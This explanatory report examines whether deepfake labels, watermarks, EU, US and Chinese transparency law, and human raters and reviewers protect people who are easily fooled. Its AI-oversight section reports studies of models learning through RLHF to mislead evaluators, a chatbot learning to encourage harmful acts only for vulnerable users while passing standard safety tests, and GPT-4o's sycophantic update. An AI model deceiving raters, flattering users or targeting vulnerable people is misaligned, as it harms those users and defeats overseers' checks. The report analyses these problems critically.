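A person can also accept that a video is fake and still be influenced by it, as Clark and Lewandowsky found. Their second experiment used a deepfake of an invented official confessing to taking a bribe. Of the people who saw it without a warning, 86% judged him guilty because of the video. A warning that this particular video was fake reduced that to 47%, compared with 10% in the control group, so it removed about half of the video's effect. In their third experiment, with a deepfake of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the figure fell from 88% to 56%.

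People seemed to rely more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who were warned and agreed that the video was fake, 62% pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and 42% mentioned the warning. This could become a problem as generators improve and visible defects disappear.

Making a witness look less trustworthy doesn't seem to strengthen a deepfake warning either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two experiments with a deepfake of a witness. The first found no significant effect of the witness's credibility on how well the warning worked. In the second, the warning reduced judgements of guilt more when the witness had been presented as highly credible.

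False warnings also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real version of the official's video was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty based on it fell from 90% to 66%. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered ratings of guilt for both the real and the fake video, but did not make people more likely to think that either was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings and suggest that platforms consider removing deepfakes instead of only labelling them.

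There is little direct evidence about whom labels help least. Clark and Lewandowsky did not analyse their results by age or other demographic traits, and their experiments were too small to do so. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' main statistical model did not include age, education or politics. Only 45 of their participants were 65 or over. The researchers also avoided clearly partisan posts, so their study provides little evidence about people with a political motive to ignore a label.

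In an experiment by Iacobucci and colleagues, cited by Clark and Lewandowsky, information about deepfakes made people less willing to share them, at least among those less inclined to believe misleading claims. If labels work the same way, they would do least for people more inclined to believe such claims, who need them most.

### Could software read the marks instead?

Machine-readable marks don't depend on a discerning viewer, because software can find them and then block the content or show it to fewer people. Gowal and colleagues expect watermark detectors to automatically check most of the content that people share online. In the invented example above, a filter that removed the 30% of fakes with labels would protect both groups from 30% of fakes, up from 20% for the stronger group and 4% for the weaker one.

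This is a strong argument for marks, but platforms have been slow to offer filters. According to AI Directory, The Verge asked Meta, Google, TikTok and Spotify whether they planned to let people filter out labelled AI content, and none announced a plan. Pinterest and DeviantArt have settings that reduce AI content, but they are hard to find and let a lot through. A filter that people have to find and switch on still depends on the viewer, so it would need to be on by default to protect people who would never look for it.

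A default filter for all marked content would also hide a lot of harmless material, since the mark doesn't show whether anyone is trying to deceive. It would miss deceptive videos made with conventional editing, which Dan found just as damaging to a politician's reputation as AI-made ones.

The bigger problem is that people who want to deceive can avoid the marks. Indicator notes that bad actors use AI tools that don't add them. SynthID is a separate step after the image is made, and someone running an open model, which anyone can download and modify, can leave such a step out. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's marks cover only its own products. Even marked or detectable content may go undetected. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

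The average rate of marking can therefore be high even when very few of the fakes meant to deceive are marked. For example, 1,000 synthetic items might include 950 harmless ones and 50 meant to deceive. If 60% of the harmless items carry a mark but only 5% of the deceptive ones do, software will recognise 57% of all items but miss 95% of the deceptive ones.

The real gap is unknown, but Rijsbosch and colleagues' results point in this direction. Platforms labelled 61% of the files the researchers uploaded without trying to hide anything, but only 33% of the deepfakes already circulating in posts about topics such as war and elections.

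Phone calls are harder still, because a cloned voice comes with no label and the listener has no file to inspect. If the scammer used a service that adds a watermark, some trace might survive in the sound, but the phone or the network would have to check for it during the call. To use OpenAI's checking page, a grandmother would have to record the caller and upload the recording while he demanded bail money for her grandson. Even then, a result of "no signal" would not mean that the voice was real.

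Marking genuine content avoids part of this problem, because a scammer can't produce a bank's or a newspaper's signature without its secret key. Google's Pixel 10 phone already adds Content Credentials to its photos, and Meta plans to label such pictures on Instagram, according to daily.dev's summary. But people would then have to know what to make of unsigned content, and C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether they should distrust it.

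A missing signature is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures are signed. If no fakes were signed, a missing signature would multiply the odds that a picture was fake by about 1.05 if 5% of genuine pictures were signed, and by ten if 90% were.

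## Which viewer do transparency laws assume?

Whether a company must label synthetic media, or tell people they are talking to a machine, can depend on whether an imagined person would be misled. Lawmakers describe that person, and courts and regulators apply the test. In EU consumer law, the person has long been a reasonably careful shopper. The EU's AI Act uses a similar person for chatbots, but the European Commission reads the Act's deepfake rule as protecting people who are easier to deceive.

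### The average consumer

*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) traces the idea to a 1979 ruling on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur that contained too little alcohol for German law. The EU's Court of Justice favoured informing buyers over banning the drink's sale. That approach works only if buyers read and understand the information, and later rulings described the kind of buyer who would.

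The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) made the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", the benchmark for judging advertising and sales methods. Courts also consider social, cultural and linguistic factors. A practice that would sway only someone less careful is normally lawful.

The directive has exceptions for groups. If a trader aims a practice at children, for example, courts ask how it would affect an average child. They also consider the average member of a group that is especially susceptible because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could have foreseen this.

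These exceptions replace one average with another. In Yu and colleagues' simulated scam, the typical participant did not trust the fake government agent, but the typical participant who spoke to the agent did. Real scams are illegal whoever the target is, but a company's sales calls could raise the same problem. Whether the typical member of "the group" trusted the caller would depend on whether the group meant everyone the company called or only those who answered.

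According to the directive's preamble, the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test", and courts use their own judgement to decide how that consumer would typically react. The legal commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) argues that judges are therefore also deciding how much protection consumers should have. On that view, evidence that a practice misled one customer in ten can't settle a case by itself.

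### Can the average consumer be biased?

The Italian bank Compass Banca offered personal loans together with insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but customers signed both contracts at the same time, and Italy's competition authority found that they widely believed the two were inseparable. The authority fined the bank €4.7 million in 2019, after asking it to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was the perfectly rational person of economic theory or someone with the limitations psychologists have found in real people.

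On 14 November 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, can affect even the average consumer, a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. But the risk of a bias alone does not make a practice unfair. Someone has to establish that the practice would materially distort that consumer's behaviour in the specific situation. Both commentaries describe this as a high threshold.

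The ruling is most useful for mistakes that nearly everyone makes. For example, a company could hardly argue that a reasonably careful customer would have recognised a StyleGAN2 face as synthetic, since untrained people do worse than chance at spotting them. The ruling is less useful for people who are far more easily fooled than average, because the court still distinguished the average consumer from a very credulous or naive one.

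Hinrichs and De Hert describe an alternative that the court did not take up, which is to treat anyone as potentially vulnerable. Some scholars think this is especially important online, where companies can detect people's weaknesses or create them. This approach would also fit the evidence on fraud better, since the message and the situation strongly affect who falls for a scam.

### What Article 50 requires

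Article 50 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires companies that provide chatbots and other interactive systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Companies that provide generative systems must add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. Organisations and professionals who use AI must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. They must also tell people when they use systems that infer emotions or sort people into categories from biometric data.

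These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to add their marks. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets Article 50 of the AI Act. It approved their content on 20 July 2026, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) delayed their application until the Commission formally adopted them in every official language. Even then, they are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

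Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling, published on 10 June 2026. If the Commission finds a code adequate, regulators will focus on whether its signatories follow it. Other companies have to show that their own measures are good enough, for instance by comparing them with the code's.

### When is a chatbot obviously a machine?

Under Article 50(1), a provider doesn't have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". According to Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, that wording was still in the Act after amendments took effect in July 2026.

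The Commission takes its assumed viewer from consumer law. A provider first has to work out who is likely to use the system, including people it did not intend as customers. It then considers how well informed and careful an average member of that audience is. If the audience is likely to include children, older people or people with disabilities, the provider has to expect less of the average member.

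But lowering the average a little does not necessarily protect the people who lowered it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people each have one conversation with a customer service bot. Ninety percent of them have a 95% chance of recognising that it is a bot, and the other 10% have only a 20% chance. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.875$$

An average recognition rate of 87.5% might count as "obvious", but in an audience of one million, 125,000 people would still take the bot for a human. Of these, 80,000 would belong to the weaker tenth of the audience, where four out of five people would be deceived. If "average" instead means a typical person in the middle of the audience, that person has a 95% chance of recognising the bot, and the test leaves out the weaker tenth altogether.

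Requiring a higher average would only limit how many users can fall far below it. If regulators required an average recognition rate of 90%, people with a 20% chance of recognising the bot could still make up one in fifteen users.

The final guidelines largely close this gap for chatbots open to the public. If the public includes vulnerable people for whom the use of AI is less obvious, the provider cannot rely on the exception. The European Commission counts people with little understanding of AI as vulnerable, along with children, older people and people with disabilities. The bot in the example would need a notice if the weaker tenth of its users came from any of these groups. The draft that the European Commission (2026) published in May did not include this restriction.

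The exception can still cover systems such as coding assistants that only professional developers can use. Even for these, the Commission wants almost no doubt about what the user is dealing with.

A court could decide that the Commission has gone too far, since Article 50(1) itself refers only to a reasonably careful person. A provider might also miss a vulnerable group's confusion if it looks only at the average result of its user tests. Disclosing anyway is safest and takes little effort, because one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier situations, such as financial advice or AI companions that people may become attached to.

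### Who has to be deceived by a deepfake?

The AI Act defines a deepfake as "AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content" that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be ...".

The definition of a deepfake leaves open how careful the viewer is. The Commission explicitly rejects the average viewer as the standard here and tells deployers (the organisations and professionals who use the AI) to consider the different kinds of people likely to see the content. If it would fool children, older people or people with less digital literacy or general knowledge, that may be enough to make it a deepfake, whatever the deployer intended.

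The Act's wording gives this reading some support, because lawmakers described a reasonably careful person in Article 50(1) but not in the definition of a deepfake. However, "a person" could also mean an ordinary person, and the Court of Justice has not yet settled the question.

If the million people in the example watched a synthetic video and recognised it as synthetic at the same rates, the 87.5% average would not excuse the deployer from labelling it. But the Commission gives no minimum size for the group that would be fooled, so it is unclear whether the video would need a label if that group made up one viewer in a thousand instead of one in ten.

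The label's design also depends on who is likely to be fooled. It must be easy to notice and understand, including for children and people with disabilities if they are likely to be in the audience. Viewers must be able to find it without a special tool, so a deployer can't rely on an invisible watermark. A label that viewers can easily overlook doesn't count, which would probably rule out one that appears only when they open a post's description.

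### The broadcasters' objection

In June 2026, associations of European radio and television companies objected that the draft guidelines judged content by its most easily misled viewer. They wanted the Commission to use an average viewer, as it did for chatbots, and to limit the definition to content with a real risk of deceiving people. They argued that otherwise broadcasters would have to label harmless fiction and might have to keep the labels on screen permanently. Audiences, they said, would stop noticing labels and might come to distrust professional media that already follow strict editorial rules.

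The Commission kept its choice of viewer but changed much of what surrounded it:

| Issue | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose perception counts | A diverse audience, not an average person | The same, and fooling a vulnerable part of the audience may be enough |
| How far the audience extends | People who may see the content at some point | The audience that the deployer can reasonably foresee, without further sharing by others |
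| Realistic but invented subjects | Covered if they could exist | Covered if they could plausibly exist |
| Film and television effects | Lighter labelling for evident fiction | Lighter labelling for evident fiction, and no label for ordinary effects that the audience doesn't expect to be authentic |
| People who miss the beginning | Repeat the label later in live broadcasts or show it throughout | Repeat the label later, where possible |

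Under the final text, a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie does not contain a deepfake, but a film with a fully AI-generated actor probably does. These changes address the complaint about harmless effects without returning to the average-viewer standard.

The broadcasters were right that labels can do harm, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that the labels also reduced belief in true claims. People may also stop noticing labels that appear everywhere, but that experiment did not test this.

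But using an average viewer as the standard would be a poor way to prevent over-labelling. It would remove labels from content that deceives only a minority, even if that minority is badly harmed, and keep them on harmless content that deceives most people. A more direct solution is to exclude effects that have no bearing on what a programme claims, as the Commission partly did.

### Who doesn't have to label anything?

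Writing a labelling rule to protect the most easily fooled viewer makes no difference if nobody has to add a label. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The company behind the generator still has to add a machine-readable mark, but the person who posts the fake doesn't have to add a visible label.

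A platform that only hosts other people's deepfakes has no duty to label them under Article 50. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as election disinformation, and marking deepfakes prominently is one measure they can choose.

AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking, not just a spelling check. The reader's protection then depends on how well the reviewer judges the text.

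Scammers are subject to the law but are unlikely to obey it.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Another part of the AI Act, Article 5(1)(b), deals with vulnerable people directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit weaknesses arising from a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An AI sales agent that singled out people with dementia and talked them into giving away their savings would be a clear case.

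This ban avoids the problem of averages because it can apply even if only one person is exploited and everyone else would have seen through the system. Disclosing that the system uses AI does not help the company either. But the ban's list of weaknesses omits credulity, which the 2005 consumer directive includes. An unusually trusting 45-year-old who is healthy and financially secure may be among the people most easily fooled and still not fit any category in Article 5(1)(b). A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques might cover that person, but it too requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

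The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Making such images is equally harmful whether or not viewers recognise them as fake, so the ban doesn't need to assume anything about the viewer.

### American and Chinese rules

In 1944, a federal appeals court held that US deception law protected even the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous. But under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, about something that matters to their decisions. If a company targets a particular group, such as older or terminally ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

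Under the policy statement, a practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even when most people understand it correctly. In 1973, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. The customer service bot in the example fools 12.5% of its users, so it could be deceptive if their mistake was reasonable and affected what they bought. But deception law mainly punishes companies afterwards, and does not impose a general duty to label AI.

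California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, does impose duties in advance. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must embed hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for detecting them. They must also let users add a visible label that a reasonable person would understand. The person making the content, who may be trying to deceive viewers, therefore decides whether it carries a visible label.

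California's 2025 law on companion chatbots instead sets a separate rule for known minors. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose this regardless and, by default, repeat the reminder at least every three hours. This protects known minors without relying on their judgement, but an equally confused adult is owed disclosure only if a reasonable person would also be misled.

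In China, the duty to label depends mainly on the type of content. Under rules that took effect in September 2025, services that generate realistic conversation, voices, faces or scenes must add visible or audible labels if their output could confuse the public. The rules do not define an average member of the public. Providers must also put hidden labels in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for them. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected synthetic.

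The bot in the example would probably need a label in China whether it fooled 80% of the weaker tenth or only 5%. This avoids having to estimate who might be deceived, but it means labelling a lot of content that deceives hardly anyone, which is what the European broadcasters feared. The rules also have a loophole, because a user can ask a provider for content without a visible label, as long as the provider explains the user's responsibilities and keeps a record for at least six months. Someone who intends to deceive could accept those responsibilities and ignore them, although the record might help the authorities find that person later.

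## What does the oversight of AI systems assume about its human judges?

The oversight of AI systems relies on real people rather than the hypothetical viewer for whom transparency laws are written. Users and paid raters score a model's answers, and developers train on the scores. Volunteers talk to models in safety tests of persuasion and deception. Reviewers check a system's output before anyone acts on it. Most of this work is reduced to a single figure or verdict, which hides how much the judges differed.

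### How many ratings become one score

The best-known way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. When raters disagree, developers usually average their ratings and treat the disagreement as noise.

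Averaging works if errors are random and most raters are right. Suppose five people vote independently on whether to approve a wrong answer. If each has a 40% chance of being fooled, the majority approves it 32% of the time, but if that chance rises to 60%, the majority approves it 68% of the time. A majority vote can also be much less accurate than the best rater. If one rater approves only 5% of wrong answers and the other four each approve 60%, the majority approves 49%.

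Where there is no agreed right answer, averaging judges' ratings can hide a dispute. A reply rated 1, 3 and 5 by three judges has the same average as one that all three rated 3. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies and not from the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different clinical priorities, such as safety or keeping the person engaged. Three people can't show how common such disputes are, but these three disagreed despite similar training and the same instructions.

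Some ratings may not reflect any stable opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale and suggests having people rate the same items twice to find the unreliable ones.

### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 35 people judge answers about long stories, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of the models' output, although it was hardly more often correct.

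| Task | Wrong output accepted: before RLHF | After | Evaluators who made more errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

More raters would not have solved the problem. If all wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of five independent raters would have accepted 44% of them before training with the general reward model and 84% after.

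However, the training itself had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the story at all. The model could therefore still learn to write convincing answers, but had little chance of learning to give correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the training with a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did this only for the general reward model, one of the three set-ups, and did not repeat the tests on people.

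This leaves little evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading when the reward model has enough information. But people accepted more wrong answers from the model with the flawed training, so the experiment still shows what can happen when whoever rewards an answer can't check it. Many users are in that position when they ask a chatbot about something they don't know. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF raised satisfaction ratings while increasing empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

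### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

Pooled feedback can also lead a model to treat some users much worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

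A simple model shows why average approval rewards this. Let v be the share of users who reward harmful answers and g the extra approval each of them gives. Let m be the share of other users whom the chatbot mistakes for them, and l the approval it loses with each. If it recognises every user who rewards harm, average approval changes by

$$v\,g - (1-v)\,m\,l$$

If g and l are equal and v is 2%, giving everyone harmful answers would sharply reduce approval. Targeting increases approval if the chatbot misidentifies fewer than about 2% of the other users as vulnerable. In the experiment, the vulnerable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent, which made them easier to recognise, but Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on those hints.

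Standard tests of flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable. Adding safety training improved chatbots' scores on these tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, so anyone relying on the scores would have thought the problem was solved.

All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows that targeting is possible but doesn't show that it happens in commercial products. The closest real case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably contributed to the problem. The update had done well on aggregate measures in small user trials.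 Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, then began withdrawing it within days.

That episode confirms that average approval can mislead a developer, but it is not evidence of behaviour targeted at particular users. OpenAI describes a model that had become more flattering in general, which is easier to notice than behaviour aimed at a few of them. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural concerns even when user trials look good. But a test of average sycophancy could miss behaviour that affects one user in fifty.

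### Who is missing from persuasion tests?

Google DeepMind ran one of the largest tests of manipulation on real people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to push them towards one option, and others read one-sided information cards. The researchers measured changes in belief and behaviour, such as whether people would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus.

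The chatbot generally changed beliefs more than the cards did in finance and policy, but was less effective in health. When explicitly instructed to manipulate, it used tactics such as appeals to fear in 30.3% of its policy messages, up from 8.8%, but the instructions often made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

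Differences between countries are already a reason not to rely on one average, but Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable groups to future research. Their sample is large, but it was split across nine experiments with three conditions each, so a group that made up 2% of participants would supply only about seven people per condition, too few to show much about that group. The researchers also recruited through crowd-work platforms, which are unlikely to reach people who struggle with online tasks.

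*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. This could mean everyone became a little more willing to sign, or that the AI persuaded about one person in eight and had no effect on the rest. The result held after adjustment for age, education and income, but this adjustment does not show whether the effect varied with any of them.

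Since each participant experiences only one condition, nobody can observe how much the AI changed a particular person. The spread of answers offers a clue when the outcome is a numerical rating:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{with AI}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{without AI}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{effect}) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{without AI},\ \text{effect})$$

If the effect were the same for everyone, the last two terms would be zero and both groups' ratings would be equally spread out. A difference in spread would therefore show that the AI affected some people more than others, even if researchers had not measured what set those people apart.

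Some researchers look at subgroups. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment on universal basic income, specified its subgroup comparisons in advance, which prevents researchers from searching for a striking group afterwards. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) varied how confident learners were when they pressured an AI tutor. GPT-5.2 gave way to appeals to authority or emotion at similar rates whatever the learner's confidence. Under one other kind of pressure, Claude 4.5 failed most often with the least confident learners, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

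The most vulnerable users may not always be a small, distinct group. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted a flattering AI more than a less flattering one, and no trait the researchers measured significantly changed the size of that effect. An unmeasured trait might matter, but the result suggests that flattery works on many ordinary users, which would make an average across users less misleading.

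### Can reviewers authenticate evidence?

Reviewers also have to judge photographs that people submit as evidence. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on pictures typical of consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. Each person judged ten real photographs and ten fakes. Four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged all 1,400 images.

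| | People | Average of four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs recognised | 64% | 100% |
| Fakes caught: Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 98% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 15% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 20% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% | 6% |

Tan and colleagues describe people's performance on the two hardest generators as no better than chance, which is slightly too pessimistic. People called 49% of Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures fake, but only 36% of the real photographs. That gives a d′ of about 0.3, which is poor but above guessing.

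People's mistakes also depended on the type of evidence. They wrongly rejected 51% of real receipts, often because of ordinary creases or warping, and accepted 43% of the fake pictures of damaged electronics. If most reviewers distrust creased receipts, adding more reviewers will make things worse for an honest claimant. Slower answers were less accurate (61% correct for the slowest fifth, 72% for the fastest), presumably because people spent longer on hard images.

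These results may not apply to judges or forensic examiners. But professional experience does not guarantee skill. Kamali and colleagues found that, before training, intelligence analysts did no better than the public.

AI models tend to miss the same fakes, so several models provide less of a check than several independent reviewers would. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues calculate that if the models had erred independently, all four would have missed only 9.9%. Much of that gap arises because some generators' pictures were hard for every model. Even if the models' errors had been independent within each generator's pictures, all four would still have missed about 29%. A second model is therefore little protection against someone who uses a strong generator.

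Tan and colleagues found that people and models made more varied mistakes, and proposed combining people with models. People corrected the models' majority verdict on 18.8% of images, and the models corrected people on 10.4%. But the overlap between their errors is probably larger than it looks. On average, fewer than two people judged each fake that anyone saw, so luck had a large influence on the human verdicts and would have weakened any correlation with the models' verdicts.

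### When the machine sees better than the reviewer

Newer models can beat people at some detection tasks. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models the same kind of portrait test they had given people of different ages. None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 clearly beat people in their 20s, who averaged 88.5%. Four weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 caught every fake and averaged 91.9% across five further runs with different practice examples.

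The portraits came from generators available in July 2025, so the best models had the advantage of being a year newer than the generators. Tan and colleagues tested models against generators from the same period, which may be closer to what reviewers will encounter.

The leading models also tended to favor one answer, unlike the average person in any age group. On the main run, Claude Fable 5 called 22.7% of real photographs fake, while GPT-5.6 Sol called only about 1.5% of them fake but missed 13% of the fakes. The paper's title describes people as better calibrated in the sense that they didn't favor one answer. The two models' stated confidence was fairly close to their accuracy. Answers also changed with the practice examples. Across all 19 models, about a quarter of the images got a different answer at least once over six runs.

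A model's tendency to favour "real" or "fake" affects how much work remains for the human reviewer. Among 1,000 portraits of which 10 are fake, Claude Fable 5 would flag all 10 fakes and about 225 real photographs. The reviewer would then have to overrule the model on 96% of its flags, despite having weaker judgement than the model.

### Does AI help make reviewers more alike?

AI assistance could help weak reviewers most, but narrower differences don't prove that it helps anyone. Suppose that a reviewer's own accuracy is p, the AI's accuracy is a, and the reviewer follows the AI on a randomly chosen share w of cases. The reviewer's accuracy becomes

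$$(1-w)\,p + w\,a$$

The table applies this to Kim and colleagues' averages, with reviewers following the AI half the time.

| | Reviewer in their 20s | Reviewer in their 60s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88.5% | 65.9% | 22.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (92.8% accurate) | 90.7% | 79.4% | 11.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick (58.3% accurate) | 73.4% | 62.1% | 11.3 points |

The good model and the bad one narrow the gap equally, but the bad one makes both reviewers worse. In practice, reviewers might follow the model more when they are unsure, which would help if they knew when they were likely to be wrong. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues showed people the models' answers, so their experiments didn't test how reviewers would use those answers.

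Over-reliance means following an AI when one's own judgement, or someone else's, would have been better. In Tan and colleagues' test, people caught 49% of Gemini-3-Pro-Image's fakes, but the best of the four models caught only 14%, as would a reviewer who always deferred to it. The reviewer would get little warning from the models' stated confidence, which was usually near the top of the scale and tended to be higher when they were wrong.

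Some evidence indicates that people readily defer to AI. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gave 407 people a fictional scenario they knew nothing about and had an AI assistant argue against an expert's recommendation. The results suggest that people tended to side with the assistant, and that a neutral assistant persuaded them more than a warm or personalised one. But because the scenario was invented, they had no strong reason to trust the expert more, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers who know their subject rely on AI too much.

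Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

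These rules expect more of an overseer than of an ordinary consumer, but they set no minimum accuracy for the overseer and don't require anyone to measure how often a particular overseer catches the system's mistakes. A reviewer may also know about the risk of over-relying on the AI and still do it, because they can't tell when the AI is wrong.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. How much the second person helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm 9% of false matches, but if the same faces fooled both of them, they would still confirm 30%.

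## What protections work without a discerning viewer?

Some protections work even if the target doesn't recognise a fake, because they check where a message came from, delay a payment or repay the loss. For example, a bank can hold a suspicious payment without anyone judging whether a voice is real, whereas a second reviewer adds little if the same fakes fool both reviewers. Few of these protections remove human judgement completely, since people may still have to heed a warning, follow a rule or claim a refund.

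### Checking the source instead of the content

Singapore's government agencies now authenticate their text messages by sending them under a single name, gov.sg. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), agencies have sent 360 million messages this way, and scammers have sent none. A scammer can still write from another number, and the recipient then has to know that a real agency would have used gov.sg. About 84% of the public recognise the channel. Major banks' apps now also show a notification when the bank calls a customer, but the customer has to notice when a call comes without one.

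Blocking calls relies less on people's judgment. Singapore's phone companies blocked over 70 million potential scam calls in the first half of 2026, and reported scams that began with a phone call fell by 49% from a year earlier. Scams that began on messaging platforms fell by only 2%. The police also saw scammers moving from phone lines to online platforms, so displacement may explain part of the fall in phone scams. To judge the harm done by this blocking, we would need to know how many of the blocked calls were genuine.

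Passkeys, which Singapore added to its national login system in July 2026, protect people even if a fake website fools them. The phone holds a secret key that works only with the genuine site, so the victim has no password to give away. However, older login methods remain available, and passkeys don't stop victims from making transfers themselves, as they did in 81% of Singapore's reported scams.

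### Code words and call-backs

A family can agree on a code word that any caller must give before anyone sends money. With a call-back rule, the target hangs up and calls the person the caller claimed to be, using a number they already had. Neither method requires judging a voice, but people have to stick to the rule while a supposed grandson pleads for bail money. They may also forget the code word or accidentally reveal it.

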